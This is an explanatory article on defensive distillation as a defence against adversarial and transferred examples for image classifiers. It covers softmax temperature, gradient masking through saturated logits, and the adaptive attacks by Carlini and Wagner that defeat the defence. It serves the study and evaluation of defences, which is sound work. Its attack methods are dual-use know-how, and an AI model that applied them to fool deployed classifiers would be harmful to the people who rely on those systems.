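# Defensive distillation and label smoothing as defences against transferred adversarial examples

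## What is a transfer attack, and what counts as resisting one?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that sort pictures into a fixed set of classes. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a network that correctly labels a picture "panda" but mislabels a second picture that looks identical to the human eye. In a transfer attack, the attacker crafts the altered picture on one network, the source model, and submits it to a different one, the target model. The picture often fools both networks, though this isn't guaranteed.

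Researchers have tried defensive distillation and label smoothing as defences against transfer attacks. Both methods retrain the classifier on soft labels, which spread probability over several classes instead of putting it all on one. The retrained networks look much harder to attack, and examples crafted on the undefended network seem to fool them less often. How much of this protection is real depends on what the soft labels change inside the network.

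### From logits to the input gradient

A classifier's last step before it produces probabilities is to compute one score per class. These scores are the logits, written z_1, z_2 and so on, and the class with the largest logit is the prediction. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, which is normally 1. Raising T brings the probabilities closer together but doesn't change the prediction, because dividing every logit by the same positive number keeps them in the same order.

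A classifier with three classes, cat, dog and fox, might give a picture of a cat the logits 4, 2 and 1. At temperature T = 1 the probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. At T = 10 they are 0.391, 0.320 and 0.289, and the prediction is still "cat". The prediction depends on the logit gap, which is the correct class's logit minus a rival's. The gap here is 2 for dog and 3 for fox, and the prediction changes if either falls below zero.

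Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, L = −log p_y, where y is the correct class. For the cat picture at T = 1 the loss is 0.17. Training lowers it by adjusting the network's weights. An attacker leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by adjusting the picture, which calls for the input gradient ∇L: a vector whose entry for each pixel is the rate at which the loss changes with that pixel. At T = 1 the loss expands to

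L = −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

and its gradient is Σ_k p_k ∇z_k − ∇z_y. The probabilities sum to one, so ∇z_y equals Σ_k p_k ∇z_y, and the two terms merge. The entry for the correct class cancels, which leaves a sum over the wrong classes:

∇L = Σ_{k≠y} p_k (∇z_k − ∇z_y)

Each bracket is the direction in which the gap to rival k closes fastest, and p_k is the weight on that direction. For the cat picture, the gradient is 0.114 times the dog bracket plus 0.042 times the fox bracket. (At another temperature T, the p_k are computed at that T and the whole sum is divided by T.) A defence can therefore weaken the gradient either by shrinking the weights p_k, which only requires a very confident network, or by changing the brackets, which means changing how the logits respond to the picture.

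### The attacks

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) defines a targeted adversarial example as an input close to the original that the classifier assigns to a wrong class chosen by the attacker. An untargeted example can be assigned to any wrong class, so it is easier to produce.

Papers measure how close two images are in three ways. The L0 distance counts the pixels that differ, L2 is the ordinary Euclidean distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. The same change can be large by one measure and small by another. For example, MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, has greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with values from 0 to 1. Raising all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives a distance of 784 in L0, 2.8 in L2 and 0.1 in L∞, while turning a single pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1 in all three. A robustness figure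 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the distance measure and the size of change used.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step. It comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The attacker computes the input gradient once and moves every pixel by the same amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

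Tiny steps suffice because their effects add up across pixels. For a linear score with n inputs and weights of average size m, the step shifts the score by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than ε. At ε = 0.25 on MNIST, FGSM examples raised one network's error rate to 89.4%. Deep networks may not be as linear as this argument assumes, though the attack works either way. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its FGSM version lie on different linear pieces of the network, with more bends along the FGSM direction than along a random one. FGSM also ignores the gradient's size, since a gradient a million times smaller has the same signs. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes variants that ignore it too, because they divide the gradient by its norm. All of these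 attacks fail if the computed gradient is exactly zero.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the FGSM step many times at a smaller size. After each step it recomputes the gradient at the new point and, if the picture has moved outside the permitted distance, brings it back within it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from random points and, on MNIST, took 40 steps of 0.01 within an L∞ limit of 0.3. When they ran it from 100,000 random starts around a single picture, the final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better.

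The Jacobian saliency attack changes a few pixels by a large amount. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) compute the derivative of every class output with respect to every pixel. They then look for the pair of pixels that, when raised together, most increases the target class's output while lowering the sum of the other outputs. The attack sets both pixels to full intensity, recomputes the derivatives and repeats until the label changes or it reaches a limit on altered pixels. On MNIST, it reached the chosen class 97.1% of the time and altered 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of the 784.

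Carlini and Wagner's own attack treats the task as an optimisation problem. For a target class t, it searches for the change δ that minimises

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} z_i − z_t , −κ )

The constant c sets the trade-off between keeping the change small and making the attack succeed, and the attack finds a suitable value by binary search. The function f is a logit gap. To turn the cat into a dog, f starts at 4 − 2 = 2 and reaches zero when the dog logit equals the largest other logit. With κ = 0 the search stops there, and with κ = 20 it continues until "dog" leads every other class by 20 logits. The value κ, called the attack confidence, matters a great deal for transfer, because an example that has barely crossed the source model's boundary has little margin on any other model. Since f uses logits and not probabilities, the weights p_k do not enter the calculation.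 On ordinary networks for MNIST and for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Carlini and Wagner report success on every image tried.

### What the attacker knows

All four methods need a network's gradients, and attackers differ in which network's gradients they can compute. A white-box attacker has the target model's architecture and weights, so it can compute that model's gradients directly.

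A transfer attacker lacks these, or chooses not to use them, and crafts adversarial examples on a source model instead. The source may be a published network, one trained on similar data, or the undefended original of the model now in service. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018), crafting examples in this setting is straightforward because the attacker can train a local model, apply any white-box method to it, and rely on the examples transferring to the target.

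A query-based attacker can submit inputs to the target and see the outputs. Papernot and colleagues call this access an "oracle" in their ranking of attackers and compare it to a chosen-plaintext attack in cryptography. Without any gradients, the attacker can search for an input that causes a mistake by observing how the outputs change with the inputs. A query-based attacker can also mount a transfer attack by using the target's outputs to label a training set, training a substitute on it and crafting adversarial examples against the substitute.

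Transfer matters even to someone who keeps a model's weights secret. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, which introduced defensive distillation, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) assume that the attacker has access to the trained network, reasoning that a skilled adversary could build a similar network and transfer adversarial examples from it.

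### How researchers found transfer, and how to measure it

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) discovered transfer along with adversarial examples themselves, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest L2 change that would make a network give an image a chosen wrong label, then tested the altered images on other networks. In one experiment they split the MNIST training images into two halves of 30,000 and trained small networks on each. Examples made on a first-half network fooled a differently shaped network trained on the same half 26.2% of the time, but fooled a network of identical shape trained on the other half only 5.9% of the time. Examples made on that second-half network fooled the first-half one 8.2% of the time. Random noise of about the same size produced error rates of 2.2% to 2.6%, close to the networks' ordinary error rate.

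Those figures are modest, but transfer between halves rose from 5.9% to 43% and from 8.2% to 27% when Szegedy and colleagues enlarged the same perturbations from a standard deviation of about 0.06 to 0.1. Noise of the new size still caused under 3% errors. Goodfellow and colleagues found far more transfer with their larger FGSM steps. They combined twelve MNIST networks that differed only in the random seed, and the combination erred on 91.1% of examples designed against all twelve and 87.9% of examples designed against one. The attacked network was part of the combination, so this is not a clean test of transfer, but one member in twelve can hardly account for a figure that high. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the transfer to networks learning similar, largely linear functions when trained on the same task.

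The transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples fooling the source model that also fool the target model. It varies with the attack, even on MNIST. A careful researcher fixes the distance limit and the attack confidence or, better, reports the rate over a range of both. They exclude images that the target misclassifies even when unaltered, because these ordinary errors would otherwise count as successful attacks. They also state whether any wrong label counts as a success or only the one the attacker aimed for.

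Testing a defence also requires a control, because the defended model has been retrained from a new random start, and that alone shifts a network's boundaries somewhat. Suppose an attack produces 1,000 examples that fool the original model, and only 450 of them fool the defended one. If 600 of them fool a model retrained in the ordinary way from a new random start, then retraining accounts for 400 of the attack's 550 failures and the defence for the other 150. A fair test therefore uses the same examples on the original model, a plainly retrained model and the defended model, and only the difference between the last two is evidence for the defence. With one network of each kind, that difference could be due to chance, so it is better to use several random starts.

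### Moving the boundary or hiding the gradient

Some defences do change which pictures a network gets wrong. The best-known is adversarial training, in which the defender generates adversarial examples during training and trains the network on them. Goodfellow and colleagues mixed FGSM examples with ordinary ones. Mądry and colleagues state the aim as a min-max problem,

min over θ of E[ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

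where θ stands for the network's weights: an attack finds the worst permitted change δ, and training then lowers the loss on it. Their CIFAR-10 network shows how much depends on the source model. All the attacks below are seven-step PGD with the same limit.

| Where the attacker crafted the examples | Accuracy of the adversarially trained network |
|---|---|
| No attack | 87.3% |
| On the network itself (white-box) | 50.0% |
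| On a separately trained copy with the same defence | 64.2% |
| On a copy trained without the defence | 86.0% |

Examples from the undefended copy lowered the network's accuracy by 1.3 points, and examples from a defended copy lowered it by 23.1. Anyone who tested only the first set would think the network close to invulnerable. These figures also lack the control just described, which is to test a network retrained without the defence on the same examples.

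The ordering in the table is expected, since an attacker with the target's gradients should do at least as well as one without them. When the order reverses, something is probably wrong with the gradients. The MNIST network that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on FGSM examples misclassified 17.9% of FGSM examples made with its own gradients and 19.6% of those made on the original model. The difference is small, but it fits Mądry and colleagues' later finding that networks trained on FGSM examples with a large ε overfit to that attack and had no robustness against PGD.

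Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients are useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples remain close by. As an extreme example, suppose we multiply all of the network's logits by 100, so that the cat picture's 4, 2 and 1 become 400, 200 and 100. The probability of "dog" drops to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which is too small for a 32-bit number, so the computer rounds it to zero. The probability of "fox" also rounds to zero, which makes ∇L zero for every pixel. FGSM and PGD on the cross-entropy loss then have no gradient to use. But scaling preserves the sign of every logit gap, so the network gives every picture the same label as before. Any example that fooled the original network therefore fools the scaled one too. The transfer rate is 100%, and it will stay there unless a change to the network moves the decision boundary.

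## How does defensive distillation make gradients vanish?

Multiplying a trained network's logits by 100 makes its gradients vanish without changing its decisions. Defensive distillation achieves a similar effect through training. Its inventors expected it to work for a different reason, which came from research on making models smaller.

### From compression to defence

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) used distillation to compress a large model, or a group of models, into a small one that takes less compute to run. The small model trains on the large one's probabilities, which hold information that an ordinary label leaves out. One handwritten 2 might have a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, while the reverse might be true for another 2. Probabilities this small barely affect the cross-entropy loss, so Hinton and colleagues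 raise the large model's temperature until its probabilities are reasonably soft. They train the small model at the same temperature and then run it at T = 1.

On MNIST, their large network made 67 errors on the test set and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's soft labels at T = 20, it made 74. In another experiment, they removed every 3 from the images used to train the small network. After they corrected its bias against that digit, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, so it must have learned what a 3 looks like from the soft labels on other digits.

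Papernot and colleagues hoped that the same extra information would make a network harder to fool. The method that Papernot and colleagues presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2016 has four steps:

1. Train a network, the teacher, on the ordinary labels with its softmax at a high temperature T, such as 20 or 100.
2. Run the teacher on every training image, still at temperature T, and record its probabilities as soft labels.
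3. Train a second network with the same architecture, the distilled network, on the same images with these soft labels, again at temperature T.
4. Set the temperature to 1 and use the distilled network to make predictions.

In defensive distillation, unlike in compression, the distilled network is no smaller than its teacher. The teacher is also trained at temperature T from the start, whereas Hinton and colleagues raise the temperature of an already trained large model to soften its outputs.

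Papernot and colleagues argued that ordinary labels make a network overconfident, because they push the probability of every wrong class towards zero even when the picture is ambiguous. If a badly written 7 looks a lot like a 1, a soft label can record the resemblance by giving 0.6 to "7" and 0.4 to "1". A distilled network, trained on such labels, should fit the training images less tightly and behave more sensibly on images close to them. Papernot and colleagues supported this with an argument from learning theory, but acknowledged they hadn't proved that a distilled network generalises better than an ordinary one.

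### The argument from the Jacobian

Their more specific argument concerns the Jacobian, the saliency attack's table of derivatives of each output with respect to each pixel. To derive an entry, start from the logarithm of the softmax:

log p_i = z_i / T − log Σ_l exp(z_l / T)

Its derivative with respect to pixel x_j is (1/T)(∂z_i/∂x_j − Σ_l p_l ∂z_l/∂x_j). Multiplying by p_i turns this into the derivative of p_i itself, and because the probabilities sum to one, the result simplifies to

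∂p_i/∂x_j = (1/T) · p_i · Σ_l p_l (∂z_i/∂x_j − ∂z_l/∂x_j)

Papernot and colleagues conclude that, for fixed logits, raising the temperature T shrinks every entry of the model's Jacobian, both because each entry contains a factor of 1/T and because the softmax divides the logits by T before exponentiating them.

Raising the temperature T shrinks the entries of the Jacobian through the factor 1/T, but it also flattens the probabilities, which can enlarge the entries. With two classes, an entry equals p(1 − p)/T times the derivative of the logit gap, and p(1 − p) is largest when the two classes are equally probable. For a logit gap of 5, p(1 − p)/T is 0.0066 at T = 1, 0.0235 at T = 10 and 0.0025 at T = 100. In this example, raising the temperature from 1 to 10 therefore makes the probabilities more sensitive to the input, and only a much higher temperature makes them less sensitive than they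 were at T = 1.

A bigger difficulty is that the distilled network runs at T = 1, where the factor 1/T has no effect. Papernot and colleagues reply that the low sensitivity is "encoded in the weights" during training and persists because changing the temperature doesn't change the weights. They describe this as an intuition that needs further formal analysis.

### Why the logits grow

The derivation holds the logits fixed, but training at a high temperature changes them. Carlini and Wagner (2016) start from this fact in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. Suppose a two-class teacher trains at T = 100. A logit gap of 5 would give the wrong class a probability of 0.0067 at T = 1, but at T = 100 it gives 0.49. The loss is then 0.67, barely below the 0.69 from giving both classes equal probability. To bring the wrong class back down to 0.0067, the teacher needs a gap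 of 500. Training lowers the loss, so it widens the gap.

The loss does not limit this growth. *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) proves that, for a sufficiently flexible network trained with cross-entropy on one-class labels, at least one of the optimal logits is infinite. An ordinary network's logits also grow during training, but a teacher at T = 100 needs logits 100 times larger to reach the same loss.

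The distilled network learns the teacher's large logits. Papernot and colleagues show that its training loss is lowest when its probabilities equal the teacher's. Since both networks use the same temperature, their logits must then be equal too, apart from a constant added to all of one network's logits. This matching is harmless when distillation is used to compress a model, provided that the large model was trained at T = 1 and has logits of ordinary size. Hinton and colleagues show that distillation at a high temperature amounts to minimising the squared difference between the two models' logits, if each model's logits have a mean of zero.

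If this is right, gradients should vanish even without distillation, because a teacher trained at T = 100 and run at T = 1 would already have enlarged logits. Papernot and colleagues don't report results for such a network, though testing one would be an easy way to separate the effect of the temperature from that of the soft labels.

Carlini and Wagner measured the size of the logits on MNIST, using the same nine-layer architecture as Papernot and colleagues. The mean L1 norm of the logits (the sum of their absolute values) was 5.8 on the undistilled network and 482 on a network distilled at T = 100, about 83 times as large. The norm varied widely between images, with standard deviations of 6.4 and 457. The two networks had similar accuracy, at 99.4% and 99.1%.

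Papernot and colleagues had published evidence of the same growth in logits. They averaged the confidence of their CIFAR-10 networks over the test set, counting each wrong prediction as zero. The average rose from 71.85% after distillation at T = 1 to 81.06% after distillation at T = 20. The T = 20 network classified only 81.39% of the images correctly, so its confidence on the images it got right must have averaged 99.6%. They saw the higher confidence as an improvement, but a network with oversized logits would also produce it.

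### From large logits to zero gradients

Returning the temperature to 1 leaves the logits enlarged, so the softmax saturates, giving one class nearly all of the probability. With two classes, for example, a logit gap of g gives the less likely class a probability of 1/(1 + e^g).

| Logit gap | Probability of the wrong class at T = 1 | As a 32-bit number |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 100 | about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | above zero, with barely two digits of precision |
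| 500 | about 7 × 10⁻²¹⁸ | exactly 0 |

The smallest positive number in the 32-bit floating-point format is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so anything much smaller rounds to zero. With two classes, the loss gradient is proportional to the wrong class's probability. At a logit gap of 500, that probability rounds to zero, so the gradient is zero for every pixel.

The computed gradient goes wrong well before this point. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the gradient in the form

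∇L = (p_y − 1) ∇z_y + Σ_{k≠y} p_k ∇z_k

At a gap of about 17, p_y is so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1, and the term for the correct class disappears. The terms for the wrong classes remain, because 32-bit numbers near zero can be far smaller than the smallest step below 1. Between gaps of about 17 and 104, an attacker who computes the gradient this way gets a nonzero vector that points in the wrong direction. It includes the pixel changes that raise the rival's logit but omits those that lower the correct class's logit.

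Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, put a bound on such errors. Before an untargeted attack has succeeded, the relative error in the part of the gradient that matters most is at most

ε / |(1 − p_y) ∇(z_k − z_y)|

where k is the strongest rival and ε is 2⁻²³, or about 10⁻⁷, for 32-bit numbers. If the logit gap changes by 1 per unit of distance in the picture, the bound is about 0.002% at a gap of 5 and reaches 100% at a gap of about 16. A gap of 500 is far beyond that.

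Croce and Hein observed this effect on a CIFAR-10 network that another group had trained as a defence. With the logits at their original size, the gradient was zero for almost every coordinate and PGD was largely ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the predicted class, made PGD effective.

In 64-bit arithmetic, a probability of 7 × 10⁻²¹⁸ is an ordinary nonzero number, so the gradient at a gap of 500 is no longer exactly zero. A network's robustness can't depend on the number format the attacker chooses. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) classes the effect as gradient masking and attributes it to how defensive distillation changes the softmax of both networks.

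The vanishing gradient also makes the network look less sensitive to its input than it is. Suppose the distilled network is an exact copy of an ordinary one with every logit multiplied by 100. A gap of 5 between two logits becomes 500, but the gap also changes 100 times faster as the pixels change. The distance to the decision boundary is approximately the gap divided by that rate, so the two factors cancel and the scaling doesn't move the boundary. The copy's weights make its logits 100 times more sensitive to the input, not less. A real distilled network isn't an exact copy, since it starts from new random weights and learns from different labels, so its boundary may lie somewhere else.

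The same zeros stop the saliency attack. Every entry of the Jacobian at T = 1 is a sum of terms, each of which has the probability of at least one wrong class as a factor. When all of these probabilities are zero, the whole Jacobian is zero and the attack cannot rank the pixels. Papernot and colleagues used this version of the attack, which differentiates the probabilities.

An alternative version of the attack differentiates the logits. Those derivatives don't vanish, but this version also fails on distilled networks. Carlini and Wagner explain that it fails because it treats all logits as equally important. If changing a pixel raises the target class by 10 but raises a class with no chance of being predicted by 15, the attack rejects the pixel, even though the second increase doesn't affect the decision. Larger logits magnify these irrelevant differences. This weakness is separate from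 vanishing gradients and didn't affect Papernot and colleagues' results, because they used the version that differentiates the probabilities.

### The 2016 evaluation

Papernot and colleagues trained nine-layer networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and did all computations in 32-bit arithmetic. For each network, they picked 100 test images at random and used the saliency attack to try to make the network classify each image as each of the nine wrong classes, for a total of 900 attempts. The attack could change at most 112 features per image. A feature is a pixel on MNIST and one colour component of a pixel on CIFAR-10, so the limit was 14.3% of the features in an MNIST image but only 3.6% of those in a CIFAR-10 image. These were white-box attacks, so the results provide no evidence about transfer.

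| Distillation temperature | Successful attacks, CIFAR-10 | Successful attacks, MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 87.89% | 95.89% |
| 1 | 92.78% | 91% |
| 2 | 87.67% | 82.23% |
| 5 | 67% | 24.67% |
| 10 | 47.56% | 6.78% |
| 20 | 18.23% | 1.34% |
| 30 | 13.23% | 1.44% |
| 40 | 9.34% | 0.45% |
| 50 | 6.23% | 1.45% |
| 100 | 5.11% | 0.45% |

At T = 100, the attack succeeded in about 4 of 900 attempts on MNIST and 46 of 900 on CIFAR-10. The small fluctuations on MNIST above T = 20 amount to about nine attempts and probably mean nothing. The CIFAR-10 figure for T = 20 is uncertain because Papernot and colleagues give 16.76% in their text and 18.23% in their table. They also give a different undistilled baseline in the text, 89.9%, and don't explain either discrepancy.

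The row for T = 1 is the most informative one. These networks went through the whole procedure, with a teacher, soft labels and a retrained network, but without a raised temperature. The success rate fell by about five points on MNIST and rose by about five on CIFAR-10. Retraining on a teacher's probabilities therefore gave almost no protection, and the large gains came only with the temperature. (Fixed smoothed labels, which they tried once on MNIST, also helped far less than distillation at a high temperature.)

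A teacher at T = 1 may be so confident that its labels are barely soft, in which case soft labels would help only if a higher temperature flattened them. If the teacher's logits grow in proportion to T, however, its probabilities at temperature T are about as sharp as an ordinary network's at T = 1. Papernot and colleagues report that the average highest probability from their CIFAR-10 network was 0.72 at T = 1, 0.14 at T = 20 and 0.11 at T = 40, close to the 0.1 that each of ten classes would get from an even split. They use these figures to explain why the success rate levels off at high temperatures. But a teacher that had trained successfully at T = 40 wouldn't have outputs this flat, because its loss would be about as high as before training. The figures look more like the outputs of one ordinary network at three temperatures, though the description doesn't make clear which network produced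 them.

The measured gradients fit the saturation account well. Papernot and colleagues computed the average size of the derivatives at each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Without distillation, the average exceeded 0.001 for 4,763 images and was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 8. After distillation at T = 100, it exceeded 0.001 for 172 images and was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908. 32-bit floating-point numbers lose precision below about 10⁻³⁸ and can represent few nonzero values below 10⁻⁴⁰, so most of those 7,908 gradients were probably exactly zero.

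They describe this as a reduction by a factor of more than 10³⁰ and take it as a sign that the distilled network is smoother. But a network that still classifies accurately can't be that smooth everywhere. Along a straight line between two images that it confidently places in different classes, the probability of the first class drops from nearly 1 to nearly 0. With the pixel values used in this experiment, no two images are more than about 268 apart in L2 distance, so somewhere on the line the probability must fall at a rate of at least 1/268, or roughly 0.004, per unit of distance. Distillation has squeezed the steep part into a thin band around the decision boundary, leaving the probabilities nearly flat around the test images, where an attack starts.

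Defensive distillation had little effect on accuracy. At T = 20, the MNIST network's accuracy fell from 99.51% to 99.05%, while the CIFAR-10 network's rose from 80.95% to 81.39%. Across all temperatures, accuracy fell by less than 1.28 points on MNIST and at most 1.37 on CIFAR-10. This is also consistent with saturation, because scaling up the logits doesn't change which class ranks first.

Papernot and colleagues also estimated robustness, which they defined as the average size of the smallest change that makes a network misclassify an image. For each test image, they took the smallest change the saliency attack needed to reach any of the nine wrong classes, then averaged these over the test set. On MNIST, the average rose from 1.55% of the pixels (about 12) without distillation to 13.79% (about 108) at T = 20. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 0.39% of the features to 2.56% at T = 50.

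The smallest change an attack finds is only an upper bound on the true smallest change, which can be much smaller. The estimate therefore rises whenever the attack gets worse, even if the decision boundary hasn't moved. The MNIST figure shows signs of this, since it lies just under the attack's limit of 112 pixels (14.3%) at a temperature where only 1.34% of attempts succeeded. An average that high must come mostly from attempts that reached the limit, so it measures how long the attack kept going rather than the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

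All of these results rest on one attack, and Papernot and colleagues acknowledged that distillation might be vulnerable to others. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) repeats the MNIST set-up with FGSM at ε = 0.3. The attack succeeded 88.03% of the time on the undistilled network and less than 1.5% after distillation at T = 100. FGSM ignores the gradient's size, so small entries alone wouldn't have stopped it, but the exact zeros expected from saturation would. Saturation may not fully explain the result, since FGSM remains ineffective even after an attacker divides the logits by T, and Carlini and Wagner could not account for this.

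Papernot and McDaniel later revised the method in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), which acknowledges "numerical instabilities" in the original. The new version is meant to avoid gradient masking by estimating uncertainty from the logits of several randomised passes through the network, rather than from probabilities at a high temperature.

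## Does defensive distillation hold when the attacker adapts?

Papernot and colleagues tested their distilled networks with an attack that predates the defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows how a network was trained and redesigns the attack to suit it. Carlini and Wagner built several adaptive attacks against distillation in 2016, all of them white-box.

### Why the earlier attacks failed

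Most earlier attacks differentiate the softmax probabilities or the loss, and on a distilled network these derivatives nearly always round to zero. Carlini and Wagner found that this stopped FGSM and the version of the saliency attack that Papernot and colleagues had used. It also stopped the original attack by Szegedy and colleagues and the newer DeepFool attack, which repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps towards what would then be the nearest boundary.

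The version of the saliency attack that differentiates the logits has usable gradients, but it fails because it weighs all logits equally. Neither failure means that the distilled network has no adversarial examples. The attack by Szegedy and colleagues succeeded when Carlini and Wagner replaced its cross-entropy loss with an objective based on logits.

### Dividing the logits by T

Carlini and Wagner (2016) modified the saliency attack so that it works against defensive distillation. The attacker makes a copy of the distilled network and divides its logits by T before the softmax. At T = 100, a logit gap of 500 becomes a gap of 5, and the gradient is again large enough to use. The copy still predicts the same classes, so any image that fools it also fools the deployed network.

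Carlini and Wagner made two smaller changes as well. Their attack alters one pixel at a time instead of a pair, and it picks the pixel x_p with the largest value of

2 ∂p_t/∂x_p − Σ_j ∂p_j/∂x_p

where t is the target class and the probabilities come from the copy. The probabilities always add up to one, so the second term is zero, and the rule amounts to choosing the pixel that most raises the target's probability. For the same reason, the original scoring rule would rank the helpful pixels in the same order if it used these probabilities. The division by T therefore probably accounts for most of the improvement.

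On MNIST at T = 100, the repaired attack made the network predict the attacker's chosen class 96.4% of the time and changed 36.4 pixels on average, or 4.7% of the image. Papernot and colleagues had reported a success rate of 0.45% at this temperature, with the same limit of 112 pixels. Carlini and Wagner also report that the attack works at the other temperatures between 1 and 100.

The same attack succeeded 86% of the time on an undistilled network and needed 45 pixels on average. Carlini and Wagner warn that the comparison is "not an entirely fair" one because they had tuned the attack to distilled networks, so the lower success rate does not necessarily mean that distillation made the network easier to attack. It may be fairer to test each network with the attack that suits it. The original saliency attack succeeded 95.89% of the time on Papernot and colleagues' undistilled MNIST network,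 almost the same as the tuned attack's 96.4% on the distilled network.

### Attacking the logit gap directly

The fuller study, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, uses an L2 attack that works on the gap between logits instead of the softmax output, so no probability can round to zero. If distillation makes the logits 100 times larger, the search for c, the constant that weighs the gap against the size of the change to the input, can settle on a value about 100 times smaller.

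Carlini and Wagner chose the logit gap after trying seven objectives on an ordinary MNIST network. Two differ only in whether they compare logits or probabilities. With a randomly chosen target class, the logit version succeeded on every image, while the probability version succeeded on 44% to 74%, depending on how the attack kept pixel values within the valid range. Softmax outputs can therefore obstruct an attack even without distillation.

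A softmax-based objective is nearly flat around the original image and steep near the decision boundary. For the cross-entropy version, the average gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ near the original and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, about half a million times larger. A weight c large enough to get the search moving is therefore far too large near the boundary. Distillation worsens this imbalance until the gradient in the flat region rounds to zero.

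The study also builds L0 and L∞ attacks from the same parts. The L0 attack finds an adversarial example with the L2 method, then identifies the pixel whose change contributes least and fixes it at its original value. It repeats this process on the remaining pixels until the L2 method can't find an adversarial example. For L∞, penalising only the largest change makes the search oscillate between pixels, so the attack penalises every change above a threshold and lowers the threshold by a tenth whenever all changes fall below it.

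All three attacks succeeded on every image for networks distilled at T = 100. This success rate alone is weak evidence of how robust the networks are, because Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful however much it changed the image. The distance between the original and altered images is more informative, and the table gives its mean for attacks that targeted a randomly chosen wrong class.

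| Distance | MNIST, undistilled | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, undistilled | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Every distance is larger on the distilled network. On MNIST the increases are 13% to 25%, much smaller than one would expect from the collapse in the saliency attack's success rate.

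To test the effect of temperature, Carlini and Wagner trained MNIST networks at values of T from 1 to 100. The success rate of the saliency attack fell rapidly as T rose, as Papernot and colleagues had found. But the mean distance that the L2 attack needed was almost uncorrelated with temperature (ρ = −0.05). If high temperatures moved the decision boundary away from the images, this distance should have grown.

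### Is the CIFAR-10 difference a real gain?

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds "almost no value", and describe their L∞ attack as performing about equally well on both kinds of network. That fits MNIST better than CIFAR-10, where the mean L∞ distance rose by 77% and the mean L2 distance by 82%. The L2 increase also holds for the hardest target class, from 0.51 to 0.92. (For the easiest target class, the study gives an L∞ distance of only 0.002 on the distilled CIFAR-10 network. This looks like a misprint, since it is about half of one brightness level out of 255.)

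The gain is small in absolute terms. An L2 distance of 0.33, spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by about 1.5 brightness levels out of 255, and a distance of 0.60 changes each by about 2.8.

The gain might also reflect a less effective attack rather than a more robust network. An attack gives only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and its search may work less well on a distilled network. Lower bounds avoid this problem because each comes with a proof that no adversarial example exists within that distance. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) reports that distillation raises such bounds, though adversarial training raises them significantly more. Larger logits alone shouldn't produce this result, since the proof depends on whether the logit gap can fall below zero. But a lower bound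 can be looser on one network than on another, so a higher bound doesn't prove that the boundary is further away.

The upper and lower bounds both rise, so a small real gain is plausible, but its cause is unclear. The temperature experiment covered only MNIST, so temperature may or may not matter on CIFAR-10. The experiment also compared distilled networks only with one another, so the correlation would not show a benefit common to all of them, including those at T = 1. Such a benefit could come from soft labels or from retraining alone. Carlini and Wagner's undistilled CIFAR-10 network overfitted badly, with 98% accuracy on its training images and 80% on new ones, so soft labels could have helped by reducing overfitting. The study has no control network retrained without distillation, so the difference could also be due to random initialisation.

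### The dispute over the fast gradient sign method

In July 2016, the same month Carlini and Wagner released their short paper, Papernot and McDaniel published new results supporting distillation in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*. In their FGSM tests, the attack almost always failed on a network distilled at T = 100. The tests covered all 10,000 test images and a range of temperatures, but they used the standard attack. Papernot and McDaniel didn't mention Carlini and Wagner's break or try dividing the logits by T.

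If zero gradients were the only reason for this result, dividing the logits by T would make the attack work again. Carlini and Wagner write that it doesn't, and that they are "unable to explain this phenomenon". They give no success rate for the modified attack, so the size of the remaining effect is unknown.

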